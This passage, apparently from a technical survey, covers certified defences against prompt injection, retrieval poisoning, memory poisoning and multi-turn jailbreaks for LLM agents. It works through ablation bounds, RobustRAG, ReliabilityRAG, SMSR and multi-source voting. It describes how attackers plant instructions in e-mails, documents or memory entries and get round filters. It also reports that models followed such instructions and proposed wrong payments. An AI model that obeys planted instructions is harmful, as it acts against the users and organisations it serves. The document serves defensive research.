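We can bound the damage by coupling a clean run with an attacked run, which means giving both the same coin tosses and the same other randomness, such as the model's random choice of words. At the start, the model has read the same text in both runs, so it takes the same action and the same genuine material arrives next. If the program deletes every token of that material that the attacker changed, the model still reads the same text in both runs. The runs can diverge only when the program keeps a changed token.

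Let m(r) be the smallest probability, over all strategies, that an attacker with r changes left never gets one past the filter. With no changes left, m(0) = 1. The program deletes the next changed token with probability 1−q, whatever has happened before, so m(r) ≥ (1−q) · m(r−1). Applying this inequality ρ times gives m(ρ) ≥ (1−q)^ρ. Waiting doesn't help the attacker, because the deletion probability is always the same.

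Any outcome of the run, such as "the agent reports the correct total", therefore satisfies

|Pr(outcome under attack) − Pr(outcome without attack)| ≤ 1 − (1−q)^ρ

This is the hit probability for independent ablation, and it now holds against an adaptive adversary. The bound counts only the tokens the attacker changes, however much the rest of the run changes. Cryptographers use the same reasoning to compare two versions of a system that behave identically until a specified failure occurs. Bellare and Rogaway (2006) developed a general framework for such proofs in *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption*.

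With 5% of the tokens kept and ten changed tokens, the bound is about 0.40. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs without an attack would succeed in at least 55% under attack. An agent that would never forward the correspondence without an attack might do so in up to 40% of attacked runs. The bound can't be lower without further assumptions, because an agent might misbehave as soon as it reads one changed token.

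A limit of 40% is too weak for most security purposes. It is higher than the one-in-four success rate in the benchmark, where the agent read everything, but the benchmark tested only particular attacks and the bound covers all of them. The bound also overstates the risk from ordinary injections. If a planted instruction is ten single-token words long and works only when all ten are kept, it gets through intact about once in ten trillion attempts.

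Reducing the limit to 1% for ten changed tokens would require deleting all but one token in 1,000. A smoothed classifier can tolerate a hit probability of 40% because it takes a majority vote over many draws. The live agent acts on a single draw, so the hit probability is the upper limit on how often an attack can succeed.

### Insertions and other routes around the filter

Deleting tokens also covers attackers who insert text. In the two imagined runs, each genuine token gets the same coin toss, and an inserted token gets an additional one. If the program deletes the inserted token, the runs are identical. As with finished texts, visible masks wouldn't work, because the extra mask would distinguish the runs. Each insertion, deletion or substitution gives the attacker one chance, with probability q, to make the runs differ, which matches the loss in RS-Del's certificate for finished sequences.

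The program must also hide how much it has deleted. If a mail tool reports "message of 412 words" above the filtered text, inserting one word changes the report. The number of results or the time taken to deliver them could also reveal an insertion.

Tools can bypass the filter too. A search tool may rank documents by their full text, so a changed word that the model never reads can still affect which documents it receives. If the agent calls a tool to forward message 6 in full, the tool sends words that the filter hid from the model. The proof covers an agent only if its tools' behavior doesn't depend on unfiltered text, or if the defender counts the resulting differences as further changes.

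Levine and Feizi's original masks, which keep exactly k of d elements, would also withstand an attacker who sees earlier masks and can only substitute tokens. The attacker is like someone betting on when a red card will appear in a shuffled pack. Whatever cards have already appeared, the next card is as likely to be red as any other remaining card, so timing the bet can't improve the odds. But the defender would have to know d in advance, which independent coin tosses don't require, and the defender rarely knows how much text an agent's run will involve.

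### What an attacker gains by watching

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) analyses algorithms that summarise long streams of data, using a game with the same order of moves as the live run. An adversary submits an element, the algorithm keeps it with a fixed probability, and the adversary sees the result before choosing the next element. Seeing these results can help the adversary a great deal.

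Their simplest attack uses numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the algorithm keeps a number, the adversary next submits the midpoint of the remaining range above it. If the algorithm rejects the number, the adversary submits the midpoint of the remaining range below it. For example, if the algorithm keeps 0.5, the next number is 0.75. If it then rejects 0.75 and 0.625, the next is 0.5625. Every new number is larger than all the kept ones and smaller than all the rejected ones. The final sample therefore consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, and its median is far from the stream's median.

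The attack needs numbers so precise that the number of possible values grows exponentially with the length of the stream. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a random sample remains representative if it is large enough for the number of different patterns it has to reproduce. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents a more efficient version of the attack, which places each element nearer the upper end of the range because the algorithm rejects most elements.

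These attacks don't contradict the bound for live agents. In the sampling game the adversary writes all n elements, so the corresponding bound is 1 − (1−q)^n, which is close to 1 for a long stream. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) calls the sampler "oblivious" because it accepts or rejects an element according to its index alone. The proof for live agents uses the same property, since an attacker can choose what to write but can't influence the random choice of whether to keep it. The bound limits how often changed tokens are kept, and doesn't assume that the kept text is representative of the whole.

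That distinction matters when an attacker controls an entire web page. The attacker can watch which half of a sentence got through, then keep sending the other half until the agent has both. The page may contain thousands of changed tokens, and the certificate gives no useful protection.

### Drawing new masks at every step

Permanently deleting 95% of the incoming text severely handicaps an agent. Storing the full text and showing the model a different random 5% at each step would let the agent see about 64% of the words at least once over 20 steps, but it would also give the model 20 chances to see each changed token.

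If ten changed tokens are in the context from the beginning, the program tosses 200 coins for them. The runs are guaranteed to stay identical only if all 200 tosses hide the changed tokens, so the bound becomes 1 − (1−q)^(20ρ). The table gives the largest possible change in the probability of any outcome.

| Share kept (q) | 1 changed token, masked once | 10 changed tokens, masked once | 10 changed tokens, new masks at 20 steps |
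|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% |

If each mask keeps 5% of the text, drawing a new mask at each step makes the guarantee worthless. To keep the single-mask bound, the program must save the filtered text and show the same version at every later step. Similarly, in their policy smoothing experiments, Kumar and colleagues added noise to each video frame once and kept that noise whenever the agent reused the frame.

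The problem also arises, less obviously, when an agent opens the same web page twice, because a new mask may reveal changed tokens that the first one hid. Applying the old mask to the newly loaded page is worse, because an attacker who knows that the third word stays visible can put the malicious word there. The program should instead return its saved masked copy. If it has to load the new version, the attacker's changes to it count towards ρ again.

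When an agent's memory lasts between sessions, the problem extends beyond a single run. *SMSR* (2026), which ablates entries in an agent's memory, describes an agent that adds an entry after each interaction and searches the same store in later sessions. If a single-draw agent makes a new mask for every session, the chance that a poisoned entry is visible at least once grows with the number of sessions in which the agent retrieves it.

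Limiting how far back the model can read would limit the number of exposures. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) certifies models that read only the last w items of a stream. It proves that an attack lowers average performance by at most w · ψ(ε), where ε is the average change per item and ψ bounds how much that change can alter the distribution of the noisy input. The theorem also covers an attacker who alters the same item differently each time the model reads it.

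For ablation, ε can be the fraction of items that the attacker changes, and ψ(ε) is then qε. If the window holds five items, 20% of items are visible, and the attacker changes 10%, average performance falls by at most 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 10 percentage points, however long the stream is. The researchers tested the theorem with Gaussian noise on speech and movement data, where shorter windows gave stronger guarantees.

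The theorem assumes that the model's predictions don't affect the genuine items that follow. This holds for a speech recogniser but not for an agent. If a planted instruction makes the agent delete an invoice, the invoice is still missing after the instruction has left the window. A short window reduces the number of exposures but can't limit the consequences of one. If each token stays in the context for three steps and masks keep each token with 5% probability, the bound for ten changed tokens is 79% when a new mask is drawn at each step, compared with 40% for a single mask.

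### Voting on each action

Using new masks at each step is harmless if the agent takes a vote before it acts. The program shows the model many random ablations of the current context, collects the proposed actions and carries out only the most common one. Some of the ablated copies will contain changed tokens, but if the action is certified, those tokens can't change which action is carried out, so they can't affect later steps through it.

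Let cₜ be the context at step t of the clean run and c′ₜ the context in the attacked run, and let ρₜ be the number of elements that the attacker has changed by then. Suppose that at every step the winning action has a certified radius of at least ρₜ. The run then stays unchanged, by induction:

- At the first step, c′₁ and c₁ differ in at most ρ₁ elements. The certificate covers this difference, so the agent takes the same action in both runs.
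- If the agent has taken the same actions up to step t, it has received the same genuine tool results. The contexts at the next step therefore differ only where the attacker has changed something, which is in at most ρₜ₊₁ elements. The certificate at that step covers the difference, so the next action is the same too.

The attacker may react to earlier actions, as with CROP's step certificates. If the environment is random, the proof again compares runs with the same random draws.

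The defender doesn't need to know the clean run. During an attack, the program votes on the altered context c′ₜ, but a certificate of radius ρₜ around c′ₜ also covers the clean context. If every step receives a certificate, and the defender's assumption about how much the attacker could change is correct, the defender knows that the agent did what it would have done without the attack.

The radius has to cover all the corruption in the context, including changes from earlier steps. If the attacker changes one word in every tool result, the agent has read 14 changed words by its fourteenth result. With 5% of the words visible, the largest certifiable radius is 13, so no later action that reads all 14 changed words can be certified. If the defense ablates whole tool results instead of words, each poisoned result counts as one change even if the attacker rewrites every word in it, but 14 poisoned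 results would still exceed the limit.

Sampling error also accumulates, but a modest number of extra votes controls it. To keep the total error probability at or below 0.001 over 50 steps, the defender allows 0.00002 at each step. This is valid even though earlier votes affect later contexts, because the program draws new masks after each context is fixed. If Δ is 0.368 at every step, as in the earlier example with two replaced words, the number of unanimous votes needed rises from 49 to 77 per step, or 3,850 for the whole run.

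Certifying every step of a run is much harder. If each step independently had a 95% chance of getting a certificate, only 7.7% of 50-step runs would be certified at every step. Raising that to 95% of runs would require a chance of about 99.9% per step. At the median certified radius, half of the steps would have a certificate, so under the same independence assumption, about one in 1,000 ten-step runs would be certified at every step.

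When a step has no certificate, the program can stop and ask a person to choose the action. If the person makes the same choice in both runs, the induction can continue. But an attacker could then disrupt the agent by forcing it to stop often, even without changing any action.

### Actions that depend on one source

Some actions can't be certified even if the base model is perfect. Suppose the agent has to pay an invoice, and the amount appears in only one e-mail. With whole e-mails as the unit of ablation, the amount remains in a fraction q of the copies. If the model can't guess the amount without that e-mail, the correct payment gets at most q of the votes. A certificate against one changed e-mail requires more than 1/2 + q of the votes, so the correct payment can't be certified.

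Increasing q doesn't help, because it raises the attacker's influence by the same amount. The gap condition, which requires a lead of more than 2q, also fails. More generally, let h be the probability that the model chooses the correct action when the e-mail is hidden. The correct action's total share is at most q + (1−q)h, so the majority condition requires (1−q)h > 1/2. The model would have to be right more than half the time without the e-mail, so other parts of the context must already indicate the answer.

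This rules out the example of adding up unpaid invoices. If eight e-mails each contain a different amount and the program keeps 20% of e-mails, all eight are visible about 2.6 times in a million. The single-mask bound is no more useful, because although the attack can't reduce the success rate by much, the agent would almost never succeed even without an attack.

Repeating the information makes a certificate possible. Suppose that n e-mails state the same amount and the model answers correctly whenever at least one genuine copy is visible. The correct action then gets 1 − (1−q)^n of the votes without an attack. If the attacker can change ρ copies, the majority condition becomes

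(1−q)^ρ − (1−q)^n > 1/2

Certifying the action against one changed copy requires at least five copies in total. With a third of the e-mails visible, five copies give the correct action 86.8% of the votes, above the 83.3% required. Four copies aren't enough at any retention rate. Certifying against two changed copies requires nine, and against three, 14.

The requirement is lower if the model abstains when it sees no copy, because those votes don't count toward a wrong amount. With three copies and 20% of the e-mails visible, the correct amount gets 48.8% of the votes and no other amount gets any. This exceeds the required lead of 40%, so the action withstands one changed copy. In the worst case, the 20% of votes cast with the changed copy visible all go to the attacker's amount, and the correct amount keeps 28.8%. Two copies are never enough, because nobody could tell which of two conflicting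 amounts was genuine.

The copies also have to be independent. If five confirmation messages all take the amount from the supplier's database, an attacker who can edit that database can corrupt all five with one change. Repeating a document in the context doesn't help either, because it repeats the attacker's changes. Researchers have to measure how often independent sources support the same action for each kind of task, as they have begun to do for retrieved documents and memories.

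### Irreversible actions

Voting on every action requires a certificate at every step. Voting on the outcomes of complete runs would avoid this, because runs could take different routes to the same result. Each run would use its own masks, drawn once per token. With 5% of the tokens kept and ten changed, Δ is about 0.401, so a final action with more than 90.1% of the votes would be safe.

Voting on whole runs could also take fewer model calls than voting at each step. At α = 0.001, 67 unanimous runs are enough, which comes to 1,340 calls if each run has 20 steps. Voting at each step, with the same Δ and with α corrected for the 20 steps, would need 96 unanimous votes per step, or 1,920 calls.

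However, the program would have to complete the full run 67 times. The policy smoothing experiments could use 10,000 episodes because a video game can be restarted. An agent that pays an invoice can't repeat its run this way, because it can't take back the extra payments.

As a compromise, in some tasks the program can save a frozen copy of the mailbox and let the agent read it in 67 separate runs, without sending or changing anything. Each run ends with a proposed payment, and the program makes the winning payment once. The frozen copy also prevents an attacker from changing the e-mails between runs, so the votes remain independent.

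The compromise fails if the agent has to take an irreversible action before it can continue, such as writing to a supplier whose reply it needs. A simulator could invent replies, but the certificate would then apply to the simulated supplier. In such cases, the agent has to vote before each irreversible action, so it again needs a certificate at every step.

### Free-form actions

Voting on a language model's actions raises the same problem as voting on its replies, because the program needs proposals it can compare. One copy might produce "Please pay €4,310 to Miller Ltd" and another "Transfer 4310.00 EUR to Miller". A program that compares the exact text would count these as different actions, so it might find no majority even if every copy proposed the same payment.

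The program therefore has to convert each proposal to a canonical form, so that actions that count as the same are written the same way. For a payment, this form could contain the tool's name, the recipient's account number and the amount in cents. The conversion must use only the proposal and trusted information. If a language model with access to the complete context did the conversion, the attacker's text could influence even copies in which the mask had hidden that text.

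Voting on each field separately can make a certificate easier to obtain. Suppose the tool, the recipient and the amount are each correct in 95% of the proposals, with independent errors. All three are correct in only 85.7% of the proposals, below the 86.8% needed when Δ is 0.368. Each field alone exceeds that threshold, so the program can certify all three and assemble the payment from them. The permitted sampling error must then cover three votes instead of one.

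The certificate covers only what the canonical form contains. If the program chooses an e-mail's recipient by vote and then lets a model write the body from the full context, a planted instruction can still make the model include confidential information. The message also becomes part of the agent's trajectory, so the contexts of the clean and attacked runs now differ in text that the attacker didn't directly change, and the induction no longer holds. Filling in a fixed template with certified fields avoids this, but the agent can then send only messages for which someone has written a template.

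The single-mask bound applies to any event that an observer could check at the end of a run, so it doesn't require actions to match. For example, the event could be that the agent has sent anything to an address outside the company, whatever the wording.

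## 2024 to 2026: ablating retrieved documents and memories

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Starting in 2024, researchers treated a whole document as the unit that an attacker can corrupt, because an attacker can control every word of a retrieved page. Researchers later did the same for a whole entry in an agent's memory.

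### One answer from each passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap, has the language model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers. As with Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature sets, one corrupted passage can affect only one group's answer. By default, RobustRAG uses ten passages, each in its own group.

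For multiple-choice questions, the answer from each passage counts as one vote. The main threat model is an attacker who adds k′ passages to the search results, pushing the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the top k. The remaining k − k′ genuine passages still produce the same answers. If the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among them, the added passages cannot overturn it. With k = 10 and one added passage, the leading answer must be at least two votes ahead among the nine remaining genuine passages.

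Free-text answers can state the same fact in different words, so RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in few answers and asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords alone. To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords the attacker could add to the final list, try every combination and check that the model answers correctly each time.

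For longer texts, RobustRAG can instead combine the model's predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns given each passage. One corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any total. If the leading token's total is not far enough ahead, the method can use the token that the model would predict without any documents.

With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and one added passage, RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, was 69% for multiple-choice questions and 34% for short answers using the keyword method. Without an attack, its accuracy was 78% on multiple-choice questions and 64% on short answers, compared with 79% and 61% for the unprotected system. Two types of attack succeeded on up to 97% of short-answer questions against the unprotected system, but on at most 15% against RobustRAG.

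Computing these certificates requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

The keyword certification procedure, as printed, also has a gap because it tries only words from the genuine answers. By default, a keyword stays on the list if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting "I don't know", or in three answers if that is fewer. If four genuine passages produce an answer and the attacker adds one more passage, a single appearance is enough, so any word from the attacker's answer stays on the list. The procedure could therefore certify a question that the attacker can still make the model get wrong. With one added passage, the certificate is reliable only if at least five genuine passages produce an answer, or if the software rejects the other cases.

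### Documents that contradict each other

Keywords lose much of the content of a long answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, instead use the separate answers to decide which documents to trust:

1. The language model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The program draws a graph in which each document is a node and each contradictory pair is linked.
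4. It finds the largest set of documents with no links between them, preferring higher-ranked documents if several sets have the same size.
5. The language model reads the documents in this set together and writes the final answer.

If three documents name Everest as the highest mountain and two name Fuji, the program keeps the three. When the contradiction model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other contains exactly the genuine ones. This is because the genuine documents agree with each other and contradict every malicious one.

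Another proven guarantee covers an imperfect contradiction model when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious. As the number of documents grows, the probability of selecting a malicious one falls exponentially, but the model must also become more accurate. With 40 genuine documents, it must find false contradictions in fewer than 1.25% of the genuine pairs.

A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes errors on different pairs are independent. The model compares the attacker's one text with every genuine answer, so a wording that hides the contradiction in one pair will probably hide it in many. The theorem therefore does not cover every possible malicious document, whereas the guarantee for RobustRAG's vote does.

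In tests with planted instructions, ReliabilityRAG performed particularly well on long answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten documents, and another model scored them out of 100. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG averaged 80.1, the unprotected system 81.0, and RobustRAG with keywords 61.2. When the lowest-ranked document contained a planted instruction, ReliabilityRAG averaged 79.0, the unprotected system 9.8, and RobustRAG 61.4.

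Searching for the largest set becomes slow with many documents, so for 50 documents Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each and apply the contradiction test to the resulting answers. The probability of drawing a document falls by 10% with each rank, so the top document appears in about 19% of the samples and the last in about 0.1%. In tests with the model Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, an instruction planted in the top document succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for one planted in the last. This protection depends on the search engine keeping attackers' documents out of the top results. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also samples subsets, by default three of eight retrieved texts, but combines the subsets as numerical representations. If one of the eight texts is poisoned and every subset is equally likely, each sampled subset has a 37.5% chance of containing it.

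All these methods need several documents that support the same answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer, compared with 31% and 19% for two other sets of questions. To test attacks on several documents, they replaced documents that lacked the answer with paraphrases of documents that contained it. With four of ten documents attacked, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. These results were obtained with much more redundant evidence than the search engine returned.

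### Random subsets of an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory is harder to protect because the agent keeps adding to it. In *SMSR*, Tarun Sharma proposes a defence in two stages. First, the server signs every entry written through the normal route, and the agent ignores unsigned entries. For attackers who wrote directly to the database, this reduced the success rate from 93–100% to zero. But a legitimate user can tell the agent that expenses up to $50,000 need no approval, and the agent may save this claim as a signed entry.

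The second stage applies ablation to the signed entries. For each query, the program retrieves the m = 20 most relevant entries and runs the model five times, each time with k = 5 of them chosen at random. Another language model, the judge, labels each reply "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The program returns a reply with the most frequent label.

Comparing the exact text of the replies would favour the attacker, because the false claim is specific and easy to repeat, while honest replies vary in wording. In one test with 15 scenarios, the attacker won 14 when the program counted identical replies, and two when it used the same replies but counted their labels instead.

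Suppose that one of the 20 retrieved entries is poisoned. The hit probability for each run is

1 − C(19, 5)/C(20, 5) = 5/20 = 0.25

In the worst case, every run that includes the poisoned entry produces a malicious reply. If the other runs never do, the attacker needs the entry to appear in at least three of the five runs. The probability of this is

10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

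With seven runs, the attacker needs four of them, and the probability of success falls to 7.1%. In 450 trials with five runs each, the attacker succeeded in 8.0% of them. *SMSR* describes this as safely below the 10.4% bound, but the 95% confidence interval, 5.8% to 10.9%, extends above it.

Sharma also tested an attacker who could only talk to the agent, so the agent itself wrote the poisoned entry. The random-subset defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials. In a separate test with entries planted in advance, a simpler defence that compares the model's answers with and without the memory did at least as well. The attacker succeeded in 3.8% of trials against it and 8.0% against random subsets. The simpler defence provides no guarantee.

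### When more votes help the attacker

The bound depends on whether the hit probability is above or below one half. The table gives the bound for several cases, with five entries visible in each run. The seven-run figures follow from the same formula, and the last column gives the success rates Sharma measured with five runs.

| Entries retrieved | Poisoned entries | Hit probability | Bound, 5 runs | Bound, 7 runs | Measured, 5 runs |
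|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 10.4% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.45 | 40.2% | 38.6% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 0.60 | 68.4% | 71.2% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 0.45 | 41.5% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.68 | 81.2% | 84.9% | 80.0% |

With two poisoned entries among 12, a run avoids both with probability C(10, 5)/C(12, 5) = 252/792, or about 0.32. Most runs therefore include at least one poisoned entry, and adding runs makes it more likely that a majority of them do. With 11 runs, the bound rises to 89.9%. If the probability that a run includes a poisoned entry is below one half, as ablation certificates based on a majority vote require, the bound approaches zero as runs are added.

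### Assumptions behind the 10.4% bound

The calculation assumes that the model gives the malicious reply only if it sees the poisoned entry. But the model may guess the false expense limit without seeing the entry, and the judge can make mistakes. If the judge labels 2% of the clean runs "malicious", the probability per run rises from 0.25 to 0.265 and the bound for five runs from 10.4% to 12.0%. If it labels 5% that way, the bound is 14.7%. Sharma found that the judge and a second model agreed on 97.6% of 84 replies, but did not collect human labels.

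The number of poisoned entries also has to be small. A user who writes three differently worded versions of the same false policy can raise the bound for 20 retrieved entries to 68.4%. Keeping the bound at or below 10% with five runs requires retrieving 21 entries if one is poisoned, 39 if two are and 57 if three are. *SMSR* recommends limiting how much each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates and keeping logs that let operators remove bad entries.

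Retrieving more entries can also hide the correct answer, as with the payment whose amount appears in only one e-mail. If only one of the 20 entries states the true expense limit and the model can't guess it, the correct reply will win a majority in at most 10.4% of queries. In tests without an attack, the defence reduced the share of correct answers from 90% to 85%.

Another problem is that the proof assumes a malicious reply needs a majority, while the algorithm returns the most frequent of the three labels. With seven runs, three malicious replies beat two correct ones and two labelled "neither". If the clean runs split this way, the attacker needs only three exposed runs instead of four, which raises the bound from 7.1% to 24.4%. With five runs, two malicious replies can tie with two correct ones. The printed algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties, and if ties go to the attacker,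 the bound rises from 10.4% to 36.7%. Returning a reply only if more than half of all runs give its label would restore the original bounds.

It is also unclear how the judge could recognise a malicious reply in normal use. The scenarios specify a true and a false answer in advance, but an employee who asks about the expense limit doesn't know it. A judge given the true limit could reject false replies without a vote. A practical version would have to group replies by the limit they state, without deciding which is true. The majority bound would still apply if the grouping used only the replies.

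### The risk over several queries

A bound of 10.4% applies to one query. If ten queries retrieve the poisoned entry and the program draws new subsets for each, the probability of at least one malicious answer can reach

1 − (1 − 0.1035)¹⁰ ≈ 66.5%

At the measured rate of 8.0% per query, the risk over ten queries would be about 57%. Most of this risk comes from the small number of runs. With 33 runs per query, the bound falls to about 0.1% for one query and 1% for ten, as long as only one of the 20 entries is poisoned and a reply needs a majority. Each run requires one call to the agent's model and one to the judge, so 33 runs would take 66 calls per query instead of ten.

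### Sources that fail together

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the parties, called control domains, that an attacker would have to corrupt, so that copies from one source don't count as independent evidence. For example, all invoices from one supplier belong to the same domain.

For each piece of evidence, the researchers identify the set of domains that could remove it. Suppose that countries A and B put a company on their sanctions lists because the United Nations did, while country C made its own decision. The sets for the three listings are then {A, UN}, {B, UN} and {C}. An attacker who corrupts the UN and C can remove all three listings, so they count as only two independent sources. In general, the count is the size of the minimum hitting set, which is the smallest group of domains that includes at least one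 member of every set.

An agent preparing a payment must determine the payee, the amount and the account. Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most k domains. The researchers call an action feasible if it fits the user's request and such an attacker could have produced all the evidence against it. Their main theorem states that an agent can safely carry out an action only if it is the single feasible one.

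If two actions are feasible, either could be correct, with the attacker responsible for the evidence against it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so whichever action the agent chooses would be wrong in one of them. If only one action is feasible, it must be correct, provided the attacker stayed within the limit. This proves that no rule can act more often than one that acts whenever exactly one action is feasible, unless it risks a wrong action.

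For a value reported by N independent sources, the attacker can change k reports and leave N − k correct ones. The correct value remains the only feasible one exactly when k is less than N − k, or

N > 2k

The agent therefore needs three sources in total to withstand one corrupted source, five to withstand two, and seven to withstand three. The earlier ablation example, in which the model abstained when it saw no copy of the invoice, had the same minimum of three. If the agent can stop and ask a person whenever sources disagree, two sources are enough to prevent a wrong action when one is corrupted.

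This method reads every source separately and doesn't hide anything at random, so it has no hit probability or sampling error. But it needs a way to verify which domain produced each document, and information about which domains depend on each other. The researchers recommend treating all sources of unknown origin as one domain, which may cause unnecessary abstentions but does not make the count too high.

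### How much independent evidence exists

Pandey and colleagues measured redundancy in a collection of sanctions lists covering 70,966 people, companies and other entities. They also measured it for software packages, where the fact to verify is which code repository a package came from.

| Evidence | Apparently three or more sources | Three or more after merging related sources |
|---|---|---|
| 70,966 sanctioned entities | 22.7% | 14.9% |
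| 450 packages from npm (JavaScript) | 16.4% | 0% |
| 300 packages from PyPI (Python) | 32.3% | 0% |

About three-quarters of the sanctioned entities rely on a single domain. Even the 14.9% figure is an upper estimate, because authorities that appear independent may share information. The researchers merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body but did not trace where each authority got its evidence.

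Evidence about a software package can come from three sources that seem independent: the registry that distributes it, a signed record of how it was built, and a reference in the code repository. In the npm sample, GitHub produced every build record and also hosted the repositories, so an attacker who compromised a repository there could forge both the build record and the reference. That leaves two independent sources, the registry and GitHub. By comparing them, an agent could detect a false registry entry, but it couldn't tell from the evidence alone which source was right.

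Where redundancy is missing, the researchers rely on information they assume an attacker cannot alter. A payment's destination account must match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list of approved accounts, and the amount must stay within the authorised purchase order. These checks prevent some wrong payments, but a supplier could still overcharge within the limit.

They also tested the method with five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models prepared payments from five documents. In 54 of the 80 cases per model, one of the documents contained a planted instruction. Four of the models followed the instruction whenever they read that document on its own. When these models read all the documents together, they proposed a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked cases. The certified method made no wrong payments with any model, because the answers from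 the other four documents outvoted the answer from the corrupted one.

There were no wrong payments in the 54 attacked cases per model, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5.5%. The attacks also did not adapt to the models. The theorem assumes that the language model reads every genuine document correctly, and if one model reads them all, the same mistake could affect several votes. In a separate test with 654 readings of genuine documents per configuration, no two documents were misread as the same wrong value.

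### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Another way to protect an agent is to prevent untrusted text from determining its actions. Pandey and colleagues describe three systems that do this. CaMeL derives permissions from the user's request, FIDES allows an important action only if all the information behind it is trusted, and PCAS checks each action against written rules. Such controls can stop an agent from following an e-mailed instruction to forward correspondence, without needing several sources and regardless of how much text the attacker writes.

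However, controlling which actions are allowed doesn't establish whether their values are correct. If the account number for a payment comes only from an untrusted invoice, a strict system has to refuse the payment. A more permissive system may pay the wrong account or amount, as long as the payment follows the rules.

Pandey and colleagues compared their method with simplified versions of these designs on payments supported by several independent sources. The version based on CaMeL and FIDES made no wrong payments but no correct ones either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule-based version paid wrongly in 18% of attacked cases and correctly in 29% of all cases, compared with 0% and 98% for the certified method. The comparison favours the certified method because the task provides the redundancy it needs. The researchers acknowledge that any defence based on corroboration would always abstain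 on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection in which each fact has one source.

The two approaches can also work together. Pandey and colleagues' method uses the user's request to fix the type of action, the transaction and the permitted sources before it reads any untrusted documents. It then uses the documents only to fill in the missing values. A fixed plan could prevent the agent adding up unpaid invoices from forwarding e-mails. But if each amount appears in only one e-mail, a false invoice could still change the total, and the agent would need a trusted record, such as a purchase order, to detect it.

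## 2025 to 2026: certificates for conversations and tool choice

A chat assistant that refuses a harmful request at first may still comply later in the conversation. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless questions and works towards the harmful one. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites one such attack, Crescendo, which succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. The paper's method, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR), is meant to guarantee a minimum probability that a whole conversation stays safe.

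### Multiplying over turns

MTCR represents everything said so far as a vector, the state of the conversation, and treats each state as safe or unsafe. At every turn the attacker sees the state and chooses a message from a permitted set, and the model replies. The k-turn certified robustness is

ρₖ = the lowest value, over all permitted attackers, of Pr(the state is safe after every one of the k turns)

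Let p be the lowest probability that a single turn leaves a safe conversation safe, whatever the state and the attacker's message. A turn that begins safely ends safely with probability at least p, even if the attacker has reacted to everything before it. Multiplying over the turns gives

ρₖ ≥ pᵏ

With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. For a guarantee of 0.90 over 50 turns, p would have to be about 0.998.

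Liu and colleagues show that this decay can be unavoidable. In their example, the state after each turn is a new number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independent of the attacker and of earlier turns, and it is safe if it is at most p. The probability of k safe turns is then exactly pᵏ, so nobody can prove a better bound from p alone.

The decay comes from allowing a small chance of failure at every turn. Step certificates and the bound for text masked once avoid this, apart from sampling error.

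### Conversation modes

MTCR tries to improve on pᵏ by dividing the safe states into groups, called modes. The model may be very reliable within a mode and less reliable when the conversation moves to another one. If each turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, each move between modes with probability at least γ, and a conversation of k turns contains τ moves, then

ρₖ ≥ (1−δ)^(k−τ) · γ^τ

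This holds for modes that do not overlap. In Liu and colleagues' example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which are moves. The probability is 0.7 for each move and 0.98 for each of the other 17 turns, which gives a bound of 0.243. They compare this with a product bound of 0.9²⁰, or 0.122.

The comparison is inconsistent, because p is the lowest probability for any turn, including moves between modes. If that probability can be as low as 0.7 for a move, p is at most 0.7 and the product bound is at most 0.0008. The advantage of modes in this example is therefore larger than the researchers state, but it depends entirely on the limit of three moves. An attacker who can change the subject at every turn reduces the mode bound to 0.7²⁰, which is also 0.0008. The general theorem uses the least favourable route through the modes, so modes improve the bound only if something prevents the attacker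 from moving between them freely.

### Why persistence cannot help

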